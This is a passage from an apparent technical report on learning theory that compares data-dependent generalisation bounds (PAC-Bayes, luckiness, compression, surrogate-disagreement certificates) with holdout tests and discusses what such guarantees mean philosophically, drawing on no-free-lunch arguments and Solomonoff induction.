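In 2021 Hrayr Harutyunyan and colleagues estimated a version of CMI based on a network's predictions instead of its parameters, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. The estimate requires many training runs, and it bounds only the average gap. Of the methods that use the whole sample, lists of priors and private priors have produced useful guarantees for networks trained on one particular sample. Researchers have mainly used stable Gibbs priors, localised priors and CMI to prove how fast errors shrink as the sample grows.

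### A luckiness function inside a normalising integral

*A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity*, by Peter Grünwald and Nishant Mehta, derives both fixed and data-dependent complexity terms from one formula. For each hypothesis h, the density q_h(z) is the true probability density of samples z multiplied by e^(−η·r(h, z)) and rescaled to integrate to 1. The number η is positive and fixed in advance, and r(h, z) is the total loss of h on z minus the total loss of the best hypothesis in the class. The density q_h therefore gives extra weight to samples on which h has low loss relative to that best hypothesis.

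Now choose any non-negative luckiness function w(z). If the algorithm returns ĥ(z) on the sample z, define

S(w) = ∫ q_ĥ(z)(z) · w(z) dz,

complexity on z = (ln S(w) + ln(1/w(z)))/η.

A higher w(z) lowers the complexity on the sample z, but it also increases the integral S(w), which raises the complexity on every sample. The integral therefore limits how many samples can count as lucky, much as the confidence budget limits the hypotheses' shares in the Occam bound.

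For example, suppose the class is finite, with M hypotheses. If w is 1 everywhere, S(w) is at most the sum of the integrals of all the q_h, which is M. The complexity is then at most ln(M)/η for every sample, as in the union bound. Now fix a prior P and set w(z) = P(ĥ(z)), so that a sample is lucky if the algorithm chooses a hypothesis with high prior probability. Each q_h then has weight P(h) in the sum, so S(w) is at most 1 and the complexity is at most ln(1/P(ĥ(z)))/η. This is the complexity term of the Occam bound, divided by η.

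If the algorithm returns a posterior Q, the luckiness function w can also depend on the hypothesis h. Setting w(z, h) = P(h)/Q(h) and averaging ln(1/w) over Q gives the KL divergence KL(Q‖P). The normalising integral is again at most 1, because Q cancels and leaves an average over the fixed prior P, so the complexity is at most KL(Q‖P)/η. Other choices of w give bounds for algorithms that minimise the empirical error plus a penalty.

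Any w with a finite S(w) is valid without a proof of ω-smallness, but S(w) depends on the unknown distribution, so a researcher still has to bound it from above. The resulting theorem bounds the excess error over the best hypothesis in the class, not the true error. Its main use is to prove convergence rates, including for very rich classes where bounds based on the KL divergence alone shrink too slowly.

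## Data-dependent bounds compared with a fixed holdout

A researcher with 1,000 labelled examples can train on 800 and test on the other 200, or train on all 1,000 and accept a complexity term in the error bound. A fair comparison gives both methods the same examples. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) does this by comparing networks that learn from all the data and get a PAC-Bayesian bound with standard networks that train on part of the data and get a holdout bound from the rest. Researchers call a bound's value for a trained predictor the predictor's certificate.

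Data-dependent bounds and a fixed holdout can be compared by which gives the lower certificate, which yields the predictor with fewer errors, and which helps explain why learning worked. The same method may not be better on all three. In the digit experiment with Pick-to-Learn, for example, the holdout had the lower certificate, but Pick-to-Learn produced the better classifier.

A holdout bound depends only on the errors on the test examples, so a network with a short description and one with a very long description get the same bound if they make the same number of errors. A training-set bound is computed on examples that also helped to choose the hypothesis. Unlike the holdout bound, it links low error to a property of what was learned, such as its code length or its distance from a prior.

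### The holdout's advantages and its price

The holdout bound is nearly exact, needs no prior and applies to the model the researcher will actually use. Computing it only requires counting that model's errors on the holdout set once, whereas Clerico and colleagues drew 150,000 random networks to estimate the average error of a single posterior.

The price is the training data given up, and the researcher has to fix the amount in advance. To see what this means for the certificate, suppose that a fraction f of n examples is held out and that neither method's predictor makes any errors. The holdout limit is ln(1/δ)/(fn). A training-set bound with complexity C has a limit of (C + ln(1/δ))/n, which is lower if

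C < (1/f − 1) ln(1/δ).

The sample size cancels out of the comparison. With δ = 0.05, the data-dependent bound adds a smaller margin to the observed error than the holdout bound does only if C is below 27 for a 10% holdout, 12 for 20% and 3 for 50%. For a PAC-Bayesian bound, C is the divergence plus ln(2√n), and ln(2√n) alone is 4.1 when n is 1,000.

A stricter confidence requirement favours the training-set bound. If δ is one in a million, C only has to be below 55 for the training-set bound to beat a 20% holdout. This is because the holdout bound divides ln(1/δ) by a fifth of the number of examples, while the training-set bound divides it by the full number.

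### Testing several candidates on the same holdout

These figures apply when the researcher tests one hypothesis. If a team trains k candidates, tests them all on the same 200 examples and keeps the best, it needs the union bound again, which adds ln k to the numerator. The table shows the limits for δ = 0.05, using the simple formula (ln k + ln(1/δ))/200 for no errors and the relative-entropy form for 10 errors.

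| Candidates tested | Limit if the best makes no errors | Limit if the best makes 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 13.3% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.4% | 18.9% |

The bound loosens slowly as k grows, but only because the team fixed all k candidates before the first test. If the team instead uses each result to decide what to train next, the later candidates depend on the holdout examples, and the union bound has to cover every candidate the team might have trained.

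Suppose each test gives only a yes or no, such as whether the error is below 5%, and the answers so far determine the next candidate. There is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates and four possible third candidates. Ten rounds allow 1,023 candidates, and the limit for a candidate with no errors rises from 2.6% to 5.0%. If the team sees the exact number of errors each time, there are 201 possible answers per round, and the limit after ten rounds is 25%.

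The usual remedy is to select on one set and test the winner once on another. With 200 examples in each, the limit for a winner with no test errors is 1.5%, regardless of the number of candidates, k. If the candidates are fixed in advance, the team could merge the sets and use all 400 examples for both selection and testing. The limit is then (ln k + ln(1/δ))/400, which is lower than 1.5% if k is below 1/δ, or 20, so separate sets are better when there are more than 20 candidates.

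*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), by María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, describes the opposite ideal, called self-certified learning. The learner uses the whole data set to train a predictor and certify it, without holding any data out for testing or model selection. A PAC-Bayesian bound makes this partly possible because it holds for every posterior at once. A researcher can try 100 training schedules with the same prior and keep the one with the lowest bound without correcting for the number tried, but trying 100 priors adds ln 100 to the bound's complexity term.

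### Experiments on small standard data sets

Langford tested support vector machines on eight data sets with between 145 and 1,428 examples. For the holdout, Langford trained each machine on 70% of the examples and used the other 30% to compute an exact binomial limit at δ = 0.01. Langford compared this limit with the PAC-Bayesian margin bound, computed first on the same 70% and then on the full sample. Using the full sample lowered the margin bound somewhat, but not enough to compete with the holdout, even though the smallest data set left only about 44 examples for testing.

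The machines evaluated on a holdout had trained on less data, but the experiment does not show whether they predicted worse, because there were no examples left to test the machines trained on all the data. The comparison also slightly favours the margin bound, because that bound applies to a randomised version of the classifier and not to the classifier itself.

Langford also tried the sample compression bound, using the support vectors as the compression set, and reports that it did not work well. The bound loosens quickly as that set grows.

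The training-set bound did better in another experiment, on thirteen data sets with discrete features. Langford used a microchoice bound, which is an Occam bound whose shares come from the choices the algorithm makes as it runs. If a step offers c options, they split the budget available at that point equally, so the step adds ln c to the complexity term. For example, a tree of depth 3 that chooses among 20 features at each of seven nodes, and between two labels at each of eight leaves, has a complexity of 7 ln 20 + 8 ln 2, or 26.5. With 1,000 examples and no training errors, the upper bound on its true error rate is 3.0% at δ = 0.05.

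Langford computed the microchoice bound on all the data and compared it with the bound from a 20% holdout. It was never vacuous, and on the smaller data sets it was sometimes lower than the holdout bound, probably because small samples lead to small trees. The threshold for beating a 20% holdout stays at about 12 for any sample size, but a tree grown on 50 examples involves fewer choices than one grown on 5,000. Here too, the holdout's tree had trained on less data, and there was no separate test of which tree was better.

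Langford cautions against assuming, when choosing between classifiers by their bounds, that the one with the lower bound has the lower true error. It has only a better worst-case guarantee, and another criterion, such as the training error, may pick the better classifier.

### Combining the two kinds of bound

In 2002 Langford published a way to combine training-set and test-set bounds. The later tutorial recommends doing so in many cases, because the training error provides information that a holdout alone does not use.

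The simplest combination divides δ between the two bounds and reports the smaller limit. For example, suppose a hypothesis trained on 800 examples makes no errors on those or on the 200 held out. With a total δ of 0.05, the researcher gives 0.045 to the holdout bound and 0.005 to an Occam bound, which raises the holdout limit only from 1.50% to 1.55%. The Occam bound can use all 1,000 examples because it covers every hypothesis, whichever examples the learner used. If the hypothesis had a one-in-a-thousand share of the Occam bound's δ, its Occam limit is 1.22%, and the researcher reports that. If its share was one in a billion, the Occam limit is 2.6%, so the researcher reports the holdout limit of 1.55%.

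The combined bound is therefore only slightly looser than the holdout bound alone when the training-set bound is useless. The learner still can't train on the 200 held-out examples, so combining the bounds can tighten the error bound but doesn't improve the predictor.

Cross-validation is another way to try to recover those examples. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Langford published bounds for it in *Beating the Hold-Out* in 1999, but in 2005 Langford still described the general results for cross-validation as weak.

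### Thirty to sixty examples

A training-set bound should have its best chance when examples are scarce. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, tested this with samples of 30 and 60 examples. They used a random process they controlled to generate tasks with one numerical input and two possible labels.

To find out how low each certificate could go in principle, they trained a separate neural network for each type of bound instead of using one standard learning algorithm. Each network was trained on 80,000 tasks to turn a data set into a predictor with as low a bound as possible. They then measured the average certificate and average true error on 1,024 further tasks, with δ = 0.1. The PAC-Bayesian learners could use part of each sample for the prior and all of it for the posterior. The holdout learners trained on one part and tested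 on the rest.

A holdout with exact binomial inversion gave the lowest average certificate, when the learner trained on 40% of the examples and tested on 60%. The best PAC-Bayesian certificates were slightly lower than those from a holdout with the relative-entropy formula. But the holdout predictor trained on 40% of the examples had roughly double the true error of the PAC-Bayesian predictor that used the same 40% for its prior, even though the holdout predictor's exact binomial certificate was lower.

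With so few examples, small differences between formulas change the bound substantially. Suppose a predictor makes one error on 18 test examples. Exact inversion bounds its true error at 19.9%, and the relative-entropy formula gives 24.4%. The standard PAC-Bayesian formula gives 34.7%, even with a divergence of zero, because it includes an extra ln(2√n) term.

Foong and colleagues proved that part of this gap cannot be closed within the usual framework. The PAC-Bayesian proof still works if we replace the relative entropy with another convex function that compares the two error rates, and replace 2√n with the exponential moment for that function. Whichever function we fix, the resulting bound is never lower than the one the relative-entropy formula gives without ln(2√n), so in the example with one error it is at least 24.4%.

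Langford asked in a 2002 doctoral thesis whether the formula without ln(2√n) is a valid bound, and Foong and colleagues left the question open. In their experiments, the best valid PAC-Bayesian certificates were almost equal to the value given by that formula, so changing the function would have tightened them only slightly further.

They caution that tasks with one input may not represent realistic data. The learners also practised on 80,000 related tasks, which a researcher with 30 examples would rarely have. As they point out, choosing the best split after seeing the results would strictly require a union bound, but this applies to both methods.

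### A finite list of hypotheses

The bound of Guan and colleagues, which avoids ln(2√n) for a finite class, starts from the holdout bound. The holdout limit, at some confidence δ₀, can fail for the hypothesis in use. If the hypothesis were drawn from the prior without reference to the sample, the probability of failure would be at most δ₀. Using the sample to choose the hypothesis can raise this probability, and the proof limits the increase.

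The data-processing inequality states that applying the same operation to two random quantities cannot make their distributions easier to tell apart. Here the operation keeps only one fact about the sample and hypothesis, namely whether the limit failed. The Rényi divergence between what the learner does and an independent draw from the prior therefore limits how much the failure probability can grow. For any order α > 1,

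probability of failure ≤ (δ₀ · e^D)^((α − 1)/α),

where D is the Rényi divergence of order α. To cover every learner, the proof considers the worst one, which always picks the hypothesis with the largest gap between its two errors. Its divergence is at most ln(1/P_min), where P_min is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. Setting the right side equal to δ gives, for all hypotheses at once,

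kl(R̂(h) ‖ R(h)) ≤ (ln(1/P_min) + (α/(α − 1)) ln(1/δ))/n.

As α grows, the factor in front of ln(1/δ) approaches 1.

Guan and colleagues tested the bounds on a classification problem with two features, 50 randomly chosen linear classifiers and between 100 and 1,600 examples, with δ = 0.025. For 1,600 examples, the PAC-Bayesian numerator for a single hypothesis is 12.0, while theirs approaches 7.6. They compared only training-set bounds, but if no errors occur, a holdout would need 49% of the examples to match a numerator of 7.6. With only 50 candidates, a training-set bound gives a lower certificate than any holdout of ordinary size, and every example can be used to choose the classifier. The advantage comes from the short list of hypotheses, since the Occam bound gives the same certificate under the uniform prior used here.

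### Neural networks trained to minimise their own bound

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on PAC-Bayesian bounds. They replaced the 0–1 error with a smooth loss during training, because the 0–1 error changes in jumps and provides no gradient. Clerico and colleagues avoided this replacement by giving the last layer Gaussian weights, which makes the output Gaussian given the earlier layers' values. The probability of an error then changes smoothly with the parameters, so the method can lower the bound on the 0–1 error itself. The table shows certificates reported by Clerico and colleagues, with a total δ of 0.035.

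| Images | Layers | Data used for the prior | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Clerico and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | None | 21.65% | 13.48% |
| MNIST | 4 | 50% | 1.55% | 1.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 50% | 29.01% | 20.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 50% | 19.54% | 18.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 70% | 16.67% | 15.95% |

The certificate of 1.44% looks like a success for self-certified learning, but a holdout would have done better. The prior had trained on 30,000 images and erred on 1.08% of the other 30,000. Training the posterior lowered this figure only to 1.04%. If the researchers had stopped at the prior and tested it on the second half, drawing one network per image, about 324 errors would have given a certificate of 1.2% at the same confidence. (Roughly 0.1 percentage points of the difference is an allowance for estimating the posterior's average error from random networks, which a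 direct count of errors does not need.)

The same calculation for the nine-layer CIFAR-10 network gives a certificate of 19.8% for the prior, compared with 20.66% for the posterior. Training the posterior reduced the error on the second half of the data from 19.30% to 19.12%. In both cases, the holdout predictor would have trained on half as much data and had a lower certificate but a slightly higher error.

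The MNIST result without data in the prior is closer to the ideal, since all 60,000 images were used both to train and to certify the posterior. Its certificate was 13.48% and its error on fresh images was 2.7%. Both figures were lower with a prior trained on half of the images. Training the posterior on every example did not help here, because it also had to stay close to a random starting point.

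However, the looser certificate explains more, because it covers everything the network learned from its random start. The 1.44% certificate covers only the last small step, from the prior's error of 1.08% to 1.04%, and the PAC-Bayesian part of the argument does not explain how the prior reached 1.08%. Foong and colleagues report that Dziugaite and colleagues, whose best MNIST certificate was 3.1%, also stated that a test set would give tighter bounds.

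### Certifying one model through another

The networks with useful training-set bounds are usually not the ones that people want to use. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, therefore use two models. The target f is an ordinary network trained in any way. The surrogate h is a network with a good bound of its own. If f gives the wrong label and h gives the right one, the two must disagree, so

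R(f) ≤ R(h) + probability that f and h disagree.

Checking for disagreement does not require labels. If the two models disagree on k of m fresh inputs not used in training either one, binomial tail inversion limits the last term to p̄(m, k, δ), just as it limits the error in a holdout test. A union bound covers the chance that this limit or the surrogate's own bound fails.

Bazinet and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They set aside 10% of each training set for validation and reserved a fifth of the remainder (10,800 images for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10) to measure disagreement. The targets' errors on fresh images were 0.50% for MNIST and 5.84% for CIFAR-10. The table shows the targets' certificates at δ = 0.01 for each method of certifying the surrogate.

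| Method for the surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, holdout on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Training on a deliberately chosen subset | 21.50% | 81.72% |

Earlier bounds that apply to an unmodified network were either vacuous or close to random guessing, at about 87% and 91% on the same targets. All the new certificates are far lower, but on each data set the best surrogate's own certificate came from a plain holdout.

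The first and last rows show why. Both surrogates trained on a subset of the data. The remaining examples formed an ordinary holdout when the subset was random. But when an algorithm chose the subset for its usefulness, the compression bound had to cover every other subset the algorithm might have chosen, and the better examples did not make up for that.

In this setting, the surrogate always has the lower certificate, because the target's certificate is the surrogate's plus a disagreement term. On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayesian surrogate had a certificate of 14.0% and an error of 11.3% on fresh images. The target made about half as many errors, but its certificate was 28.1%. Correcting the surrogate's mistakes adds to the target's certificate, because each correction counts as a disagreement.

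Labelling the disagreement images and testing the targets on them directly would have given much lower certificates, about 0.7% for MNIST and 6.4% for CIFAR-10, if the targets had the same error rates on those images as on fresh ones. The surrogate method is therefore useful mainly when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. The target can then train on every labelled example, and only the surrogate has to hold some out.

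The disagreement bound is also useful when neither model has a good certificate. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the parameters of two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to 4 bits and compared each with its original on product reviews. The disagreement bound was about 2% for the best 4-bit versions, so rounding raised the error by at most about two percentage points. A company can use such a bound to judge whether a cheaper version of a model is an acceptable replacement without establishing how good the original was.

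### When each method should win

The choice depends mainly on how much the extra training examples improve the predictor. Suppose a predictor trained on 800 examples makes 12 errors on a holdout of 200, which gives an error rate of 6% and a certificate of 9.5% at δ = 0.05. The table shows how small the KL divergence must be for a PAC-Bayesian predictor trained on all 1,000 examples to get a lower certificate.

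| Average empirical error after training on all 1,000 | Largest KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 4% | 15 |
| 3% | 26 |

If the extra 200 examples do not improve the predictor, the posterior can hardly diverge from the prior. If they halve its error, the divergence can be as large as 26. An improvement this large is plausible when examples are scarce or when the problem resembles parity, where learning fails until the sample reaches a certain size. A prior learned from related tasks or earlier data can keep the divergence this low, but for a large network, a prior centred at random starting weights usually cannot.

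For a preferent compression scheme, the bound depends on the size of the compression set plus the number of errors on the other examples. To beat the same 9.5%, this total has to be at most about 68 out of 1,000, so a learner that errs on 30 of the other examples can have a compression set of at most about 38. Compression should give a tighter bound than the holdout when a few examples determine the hypothesis, as with a rectangle or a wide-margin classifier, and a looser one on problems like CIFAR-10, where Pick-to-Learn had to retain many images.

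With large samples, the holdout is hard to beat. If a researcher has 100,000 examples and holds out 10,000, a 6% error rate on them gives a certificate of 6.4%. Even a perfect training-set bound could lower this by only 0.4 percentage points unless the predictor improved, and training on 100,000 examples instead of 90,000 rarely improves it much.

The experiments with 30 examples show that small samples do not always favour a training-set bound. The choice of goal matters more when the sample is small. Holding out more than half of the sample may give the lowest certificate, but a researcher who needs the best predictor should train on all of it and accept a higher certificate.

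## What a data-dependent guarantee is evidence for

The theorems limit how often a procedure produces false certificates over many samples, but a researcher has only one sample. If that sample yields a certificate of 1.5% with δ = 0.05, the theorems do not support the conclusion that the chosen hypothesis has a 95% chance of erring on at most 1.5% of new examples.

### The probability belongs to the procedure

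Even the plain holdout bound shows the difference. Suppose 10,000 teams each test one classifier on 200 fresh examples. The classifier's true error is 2% for 9,900 teams and 0.1% for the other 100. A team that sees no errors reports an upper limit of 1.5% on the true error, which is false if its classifier's true error is 2%. Such a classifier makes no errors on 200 examples only 1.8% of the time, so about 174 teams report a false limit. Teams that see one or more errors report a limit of at least 2.35%, which is correct for both kinds of classifier. Overall, 1.7% of the teams are wrong, which is within the 5% that the bound allows.

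About 82 of the 100 better classifiers also pass without an error, which brings the number of perfect records to 256. Of the teams with those records, 174 (68%) have stated a false limit. If the sizes of the two groups were swapped, only about 0.02% of the perfect records would come with a false limit. The bound is 1.5% in both cases because it doesn't use the proportions of the two groups. A team that wants a probability for its own sample has to guess those proportions, and the probability is only as good as the guess.

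Data-dependent bounds have the same gap between the average and the particular case. Under the stratification lemma, the limit for luckiness value i fails with probability at most δpᵢ. If a fraction qᵢ of all samples have that value, the limit can fail on at most δpᵢ/qᵢ of them. If δ = 0.05 is split equally among ten luckiness values, δpᵢ is 0.5%. The limit can then fail on at most 1% of the samples with a given value if half of all samples have it, but on up to 83% if only 0.6% do. The guarantee is therefore weakest for exceptionally lucky samples, which have the lowest limits.

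Sometimes the sample cannot show whether the chosen hypothesis has a low true error. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that we can restate for classifiers. One of 1,025 candidates is always right, the other 1,024 guess by coin flips, and nobody knows which is which. With ten examples, there is a 37% chance that exactly one of the guessers also gets them all right. The learner then picks between two candidates with identical records, so the true error of its choice is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2, and no calculation from those ten examples can determine which. The Occam bound remains valid because it only guarantees that the error is at most 99%.

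Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels for each new input, controls the chance of missing the right label over the draw of both the sample and the new input. The rule built from one particular sample can therefore miss more often. Gorriz (2026) points out in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* that cross-validation does not necessarily estimate the error of the model finally fitted to all the data. By contrast, the bounds in the earlier sections that hold with probability 1 − δ limit the error of the hypothesis or posterior that the learner produced from this sample.

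### Why the rule has to come first

A procedure has a failure rate only if we know what the researcher would have done with every other sample. The luckiness function or prior must therefore be fixed before the researcher sees the data. Any sample is lucky by some standard, and a researcher who has already seen the sample can always find such a standard. Suppose ten luckiness functions each give a valid bound at δ = 0.05, and the researcher reports the lowest bound. That bound can be false for up to half of all samples, unless the researcher listed the ten functions beforehand and divided δ among them.

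The proofs require the prior to be independent of the sample, and the date when it was chosen matters only as evidence of that independence. A colleague who knows nothing about the examples can write down a valid prior a year after they were collected, but a prior from someone who used the same examples in an earlier project may be invalid. Independence is hard to ensure for famous data sets such as MNIST. Decades of published results on those images have shaped which architectures and training methods people try, so the prior in a new bound may depend on the images even if the person who chose it had never looked at them.

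### A valid prior and a good one

A prior chosen independently of the data is valid but can still be useless. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions from the set of numbers 0 to 18 to itself. We observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to predict f(0). Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit, exactly 19¹⁵ give each possible value of f(0), so a uniform prior favours none of these values.

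Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which predicts 0. But the function

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19,

fits just as well and predicts 9. We might object that f₂ comes from the large class of cubic polynomials, which has 130,321 members, whereas f₁ belongs to the 361 linear functions. However, f₂ also belongs to a class of 361, the polynomials of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. If a researcher spreads P equally over either class, ln(1/P) is 5.9, so f₁ under one prior and f₂ under the other get the same Occam bound.

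Someone who chose the second class because of the three observations has violated the requirement that the prior be independent of the data. The cubic polynomials divide into 361 such classes, one for each pair of leading coefficients, and allowing a free choice among them adds another 5.9 to the complexity term, which brings it back to its value for the whole cubic class. But a person who happened to write down the second class in advance has a valid prior. If f₁ is the true function, every member of that class is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs, because it differs from f₁ by a cubic polynomial, which has at most three zeros. The bound would still hold, but the empirical error would be very high. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress, a small gap between empirical and true error does not mean that either is small.

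The standard complexity terms do not favour a set of hypotheses over a transformed copy of it. Ebtekar and colleagues show that flipping every hypothesis's labels on any one fixed set of inputs leaves the VC dimension unchanged. Likewise, the KL divergence stays the same when the same invertible transformation is applied to the prior and posterior. The usual bound for linear classifiers appears to favour small weights only because the class is centred at zero, and any other centre would work equally well.

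### No free lunch

The counting argument in the 19-element example is a no-free-lunch theorem. If any target function is possible, then among the functions that fit the observations, every label is equally common at each unobserved input. Averaged over these functions, no learner predicts the unobserved labels better than chance, so a learner that does better than chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others.

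The Occam bound can hold even when the limit it gives is false every time a hypothesis fits the data. Suppose every label in a huge domain is an independent coin flip, and a researcher has listed 1,000 hypotheses. If one of them fits 100 examples, the bound gives a limit of 9.9% on its error, but its true error is still about 1/2. The theorem still holds because the chance that any of the 1,000 fits is below one in 10²⁷. In practice, a good fit is convincing because we believe that real labels are not random like this, and that belief is not part of the bound.

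Past success can't by itself justify preferring f₁, because learning from past problems which functions to expect is itself a learning problem, and the same counting applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature computes some function on the 19 numbers, and it survives a day only if it gets that day's input right. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, those that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, when only one in 19 of them survives. They can do better only if the initial population already favoured some functions.

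One can reply that a uniform distribution over all functions is itself a strong assumption and describes real data poorly. I think that reply is right, but it is an empirical claim, and anyone who defends it with past data faces the higher-level problem again.

### The answer from algorithmic information theory

Ebtekar and colleagues look for an answer in Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs, giving shorter programs more weight. Its loss is the logarithmic loss used for language models, measured in bits. If program i has weight wᵢ, the mixture assigns any data at least wᵢ times the probability that program i does, so its total loss exceeds that program's by at most log₂(1/wᵢ). For a program with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the excess is at most 1,000 bits, or an average of a thousandth of a bit per prediction over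 a million predictions. The term log₂(1/wᵢ) plays the same role as ln(1/P(h)) in the Occam bound, but this result needs no assumption about how the data arise.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and a suitable language can make any chosen function short. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length from an "information vantage point", a computer with access to everything the predictor's designer already has, including all known languages and software. Their main theorem shows that, from this vantage point, any rival predictor's gain over Solomonoff induction is at most, up to a constant, the number of bits of information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what was already available. A program containing next year's football results would easily outperform Solomonoff induction at predicting them, but nobody can write it, and Ebtekar and colleagues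 prove that no short program can be expected to generate such information.

This justifies the preference without claiming that the world is simple. They accept that the method may predict badly, and claim only that no available alternative would do substantially better. The justification has considerable limitations. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the theorem covers only the logarithmic loss. If we count mistakes instead, there is a sequence on which Solomonoff induction errs at every step, although one of the two constant predictions, "always 0" or "always 1", would be right at least half the time. They regard that sequence as unnatural.

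For the bounds in this report, the argument supports using a code-length prior written in the richest available language, which can include pretrained models. This fits the earlier image experiments, where starting from a pretrained network lowered the compression bounds. But the language must still be independent of the sample, and the theorem does not bound the true error.

### Sterkenburg's narrower justification

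The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg doubts that this approach justifies a preference for simplicity. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) argues that the preference for short programs is better seen as an assumption that a computable process describes the data.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, also by Sterkenburg, defends a more modest claim. The VC bound guarantees that a learner that minimises empirical error has a true error close to the lowest in its class of hypotheses, and the guarantee is better for a simpler class. A researcher with this goal therefore has a reason to choose a simple class, whether or not simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The reason is relative to a class the researcher already considers worth using.

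In the 19-element example, this argument favours either class of 361 functions over the full cubic class, but gives no reason to prefer the linear functions to the other 360 classes. Ebtekar and colleagues think a theory of generalisation should provide that reason. Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argued in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) that most standard algorithms take a model as an input alongside the data. On that view, the no-free-lunch theorems are a problem only for attempts to justify an algorithm without any model. This seems to me to describe the bounds covered here better, because each takes P, the luckiness function or the compression scheme as given, and no proof depends on that choice being sensible.

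### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long asked whether a theory gains more support from data it predicted than from data its author used to construct it. On one view, how the author arrived at the theory should not matter, since the theory and the data are the same in both cases.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), argue that how a theory was built matters when it is evidence about overfitting. Observations mix a regularity with noise. A scientist who accommodates the data, by fitting a curve to all the points, may have fitted the noise too, and we cannot tell from the close fit whether this happened. If another scientist builds a curve from half of the points and it predicts the other half, that is evidence that the curve follows the regularity. Accommodation is therefore a poor method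 only if nothing guards against overfitting. A scientist who accommodates the data but penalises extra parameters, for example with Akaike's criterion, may end up with the better theory because they used more data.

Generalisation bounds quantify this argument. Suppose a hypothesis makes no errors on 1,000 examples, and δ is 0.05. If the hypothesis was fixed before the data were seen, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.3%. If it was chosen afterwards from a million equally weighted candidates, the bound is 1.7%, the same as for about 180 successful predictions. Using 900 examples to build the hypothesis and only the last 100 to test its predictions gives a higher bound, 3.0%. Each accommodated example therefore supports a hypothesis less than a successful prediction does, but many accommodated examples can outweigh a few successful predictions.

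The bounds also make accommodation a matter of degree. In a PAC-Bayesian bound, a model with a million parameters receives only a small penalty if training hardly moved them, whereas Akaike's criterion penalises every parameter that was free to move. Compression bounds distinguish two ways of using data that the philosophical question tends to treat as one. A learner with a compression set of ten may have consulted the other 990 examples when choosing it. A preferent learner's choice does not depend on them, which lowered the limit on its error from 6.4% to 2.2%. Both learners fit the 990 examples equally well, but the preferent learner's fit to them is closer to real prediction.

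This supports Hitchcock and Sober's main point, provided that someone fixed the agreed prior independently of the data. The Occam limit is then the same whoever thought of the hypothesis first. If nobody fixed the prior that way, a public prediction is valuable because it proves that at least one hypothesis was chosen before the data were seen.

### Can a bound be tight for every distribution?

A valid bound may be far above the true error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the class is very rich, no bound that uses only the class, the training sample and the returned hypothesis can be close to the true error for all algorithms and all distributions.

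Suppose a class can label 2,000 inputs in every possible way, the true labelling is equally likely to be any of the 2²⁰⁰⁰, and 1,000 training examples are drawn from those inputs. One learner favours a particular labelling that happens to be the true one, so its error is 0. Another picks at random among all the labellings that fit the sample. At least half of the inputs are unseen, and it is wrong on about half of those, so its error is about 25% or more. The sample and hypothesis have the same joint distribution in both cases because, given the sample, the true labelling is also equally likely to be any labelling that fits it. A bound that depends only on the sample and hypothesis therefore cannot be used to distinguish the two learners, and any such estimate of the error must be off by about 12.5 percentage points or more for at least one of them.

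PAC-Bayesian bounds with a fixed prior fall under this result, and a count shows how. For an Occam limit below 25% here, ln(1/P(h)) can be at most 247. At most 2³⁵⁶ of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ labellings can have a share that large. The prior decides which ones, so this is the no-free-lunch problem again. (The limitation that Livni and Moran proved for thresholds is different, since thresholds are easy to learn.)

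A bound might do better if it could also depend on the algorithm, but Gastpar and colleagues show that there is then a trade-off between learning well and estimating the error accurately. One example is a parity learner that favours a particular family of hidden subsets and returns a member of it whenever one fits the sample. With 990 bits and 800 examples, for any deterministic learner of this kind and any way of estimating its error from the sample, there is a hidden subset for which the estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability above 32%. A favoured subset may fit the sample because it is the true one or by coincidence, and the learner behaves the same way in both cases. Twenty fresh examples would be enough to tell the cases apart, since a wrong subset fits all twenty with probability about one in a million.

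### Assumptions and replies

These theorems rule out a bound that is low whenever the true error is low. Valid bounds still hold. If one gives 3% on a real data set, that guarantee is as good as before, because looseness can only make a bound too high.

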